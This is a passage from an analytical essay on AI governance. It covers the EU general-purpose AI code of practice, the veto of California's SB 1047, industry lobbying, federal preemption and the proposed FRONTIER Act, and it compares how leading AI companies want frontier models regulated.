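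Wiener and the other sponsors therefore wanted a new promise to cover the time until stronger laws were in place. Opponents of legislation could still use such a promise as a substitute for those laws, by arguing that it had solved the problem.

### The European code of practice

In the European Union, the law came before the voluntary code of practice, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet the duties the AI Act placed on them from August 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these developers, while its chapter on safety and security is for those with the most advanced models.

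A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act. Suppose two developers must show that they have adequately reduced the risk of a model helping with cyberattacks, and only one has signed the code. The signatory can show that it followed the code's measures, while the other developer has to persuade the European Commission that its own method is good enough. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

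The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

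Mistral signed the code even though it had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires developers to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but requires only limited publication. Mistral may therefore be doing much more on safety than outsiders can see, or it may be relying on the office to tolerate delay.

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not enforce these duties. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to correct a problem and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The highest fine is 3 percent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human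 control and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

Euronews wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that enforcement made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The AI Office may still depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it, even if it has the strongest powers of any AI regulator in the West.

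The EU had already tried moving a voluntary text into a legal framework. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a code of practice on disinformation in 2018. The Commission found gaps in it, and the signatories agreed on a stronger version in 2022. Since July 2025 it has been a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The largest platforms that signed must have independent auditors check every year whether they follow it.

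Platforms could still abandon their promises before they gained legal weight. Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube. If AI developers expect a law to make their frameworks enforceable, they have the same reason to loosen those frameworks beforehand.

### The veto of Senate Bill 1047

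The best-known case for the substitute claim is Senate Bill 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Scott Wiener. California's legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic secured several amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

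Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, four months after 16 companies made the Seoul commitments. The timing fits the claim that voluntary commitments substitute for law, but Newsom's stated reasons don't fit it well. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that company promises had made a law unnecessary. In his response to the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

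Newsom then asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and legislators cited the group's report when they passed Senate Bill 53 a year later. The new law kept the requirement to publish a framework, which leading developers were already doing, but dropped mandatory audits and the duty to take reasonable care. Company practice probably helped shape this compromise by giving legislators something the governor would sign, though it is much harder to show that company practice caused the veto.

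### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have sometimes asked governments to accept a voluntary commitment in place of compliance with a law. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Senate Bill 53 contains only a narrow version of this idea. The state can let a developer follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own, even if the federal standard is only guidance, but only if it is about as strict as California's or stricter.

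They have also used lobbying and political donations. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Brockman gave money as an individual, and a year later he signed the White House accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

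Opponents of regulation spend heavily on elections, which suggests that they don't trust promises alone to prevent legislation. A promise can still give a friendly candidate a respectable reason to vote against a bill.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call federal preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

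President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The Justice Department could sue states, and the administration could withhold federal broadband money. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

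The effect of preemption depends on what, if anything, replaces the state laws. If Congress overrode them without setting a federal standard, the 2026 accord and the companies' own frameworks would become the main US rules on catastrophic risk. If Congress replaced them with a stricter federal law, developers would have more duties than before.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, combined a federal standard with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft also adopted Illinois's idea of outside audits and would have required them twice a year for large developers, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a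 safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July with four other members. The bill covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and sorts their developers by size.

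A developer would count as "large" if it had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed private verifier.

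The outside auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework, and the outside verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so a developer couldn't withhold a bad report, as it could under the accord. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which would attract firms to the work but make careless assessments less risky for them.

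Other parts of the bill go well beyond any promise the companies have made together. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, such as publishing a framework late. The bill also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

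In return, states would lose their power to impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. They would keep their laws on consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to BillTrack50, and state attorneys general could sue under the federal law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office, the sponsors say that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The exchange would probably strengthen oversight if officials wrote demanding requirements, but states would have much less room to make up for weak ones.

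In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its text shows how far voluntary commitments can serve as a draft for law. Developers wrote frameworks for themselves, California made frameworks compulsory, Illinois added audits, and federal legislators built on both states' laws.

### Evidence that a promise stopped a bill

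On 29 September 2026 opponents in the Senate blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board. President Trump and the six companies signed their accord the same day. Congress was already deadlocked over AI, so the bill might have failed even without the accord.

Changed votes would be better evidence. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and has 62 supporters before a company makes a promise. If five of them then withdraw and cite the promise as their reason, the promise probably stopped the bill. If the bill instead had 48 supporters both before and after, the promise did not change the outcome, even if opponents often mentioned it in speeches.

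Private records could also settle the question, for example an email in which a company offers a commitment if a senator drops a bill. A third approach is to compare bills on different AI subjects in the same Congress. If a promise on catastrophic risk prevents legislation, bills on that subject should stall while bills on other subjects, such as chatbots for children, advance. If all of them stall, party politics is the more likely cause.

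No evidence of this kind appears to be public for Warner's bill. Other cases have plausible explanations that don't involve promises. Canada's AI bill died because the prime minister suspended Parliament. Britain's government reportedly delayed its own bill in 2025 partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Voluntary commitments may still take the place of legislation at an earlier stage, when a minister or committee chair decides that a subject is under control and never requests a bill, but such decisions leave little evidence.

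### What companies ask for

By autumn 2026 most leading developers were asking for some regulation of frontier AI, but disagreed about how much power it should give the government. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies, including Microsoft's from 2023.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
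|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
| OpenAI | The existing federal testing centre would test models; no position on blocking them | Independent audits under every state law |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
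| Microsoft | A regulator would license models before deployment | Tests as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release | No mention of audits |

Google's proposal is closest to self-regulation, because the developer would certify its own model and the auditor would start from the developer's process. Anthropic's is furthest from it. Random assignment of auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

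The companies also differ on state laws. Anthropic opposes preemption unless a federal law at least matches its own proposal. OpenAI treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

The sharpest disagreement is over speed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued for slowing the development of frontier AI. Anthropic also wants a global body that could pause or slow releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagrees, and wrote that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Many employees side with Amodei. By November, 1,386 people at frontier companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks", according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026).

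A company can sincerely want a law that forces it to slow down. It may lose heavily by slowing down alone but gain from a rule that also binds its rival, as in the earlier example of two competing developers.

A company's position on a particular bill is much better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation, which commits it to nothing. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI models, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 before it passed, although the bill required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

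### Whether large developers gain from the rules

Critics object that large developers help write rules that suit them and burden their rivals. Pielemeier and colleagues note that some competitors have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals. One competitor, the Canadian developer Cohere, published a reply titled *Who gets to define the rules for AI*.

The objection has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company of any size. If a framework, an audit and a legal team cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Licensing, which Microsoft proposed in 2023, could protect established developers more, since a new company might have to wait for permission before selling anything.

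Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act would reserve its own for developers that pass that threshold and also spend heavily on AI. These exemptions weaken the claim that the laws exist to crush start-ups. But they also mean that a young company with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals' without having to publish a framework.

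This gap could grow under the FRONTIER Act. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could fall below 10²⁶ calculations, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

Meta refused to sign the EU code and rejects review before release, though it could easily afford to comply. This is hard to explain if regulation mainly benefits the largest companies. A large developer that lags behind the leaders, or wants to publish its model weights, may expect to lose from rules that would help Anthropic or OpenAI.

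Legislators can judge a company's proposal partly by whether it would require the company to change anything. A duty to publish a framework requires little new work from a leading developer, because it already has one. Anthropic might lose months of sales if an agency could block a release, so its support for that power is more convincing than its support for frameworks. A company could still gain from the agency's tests, however, if it expects to pass them before its rivals do.
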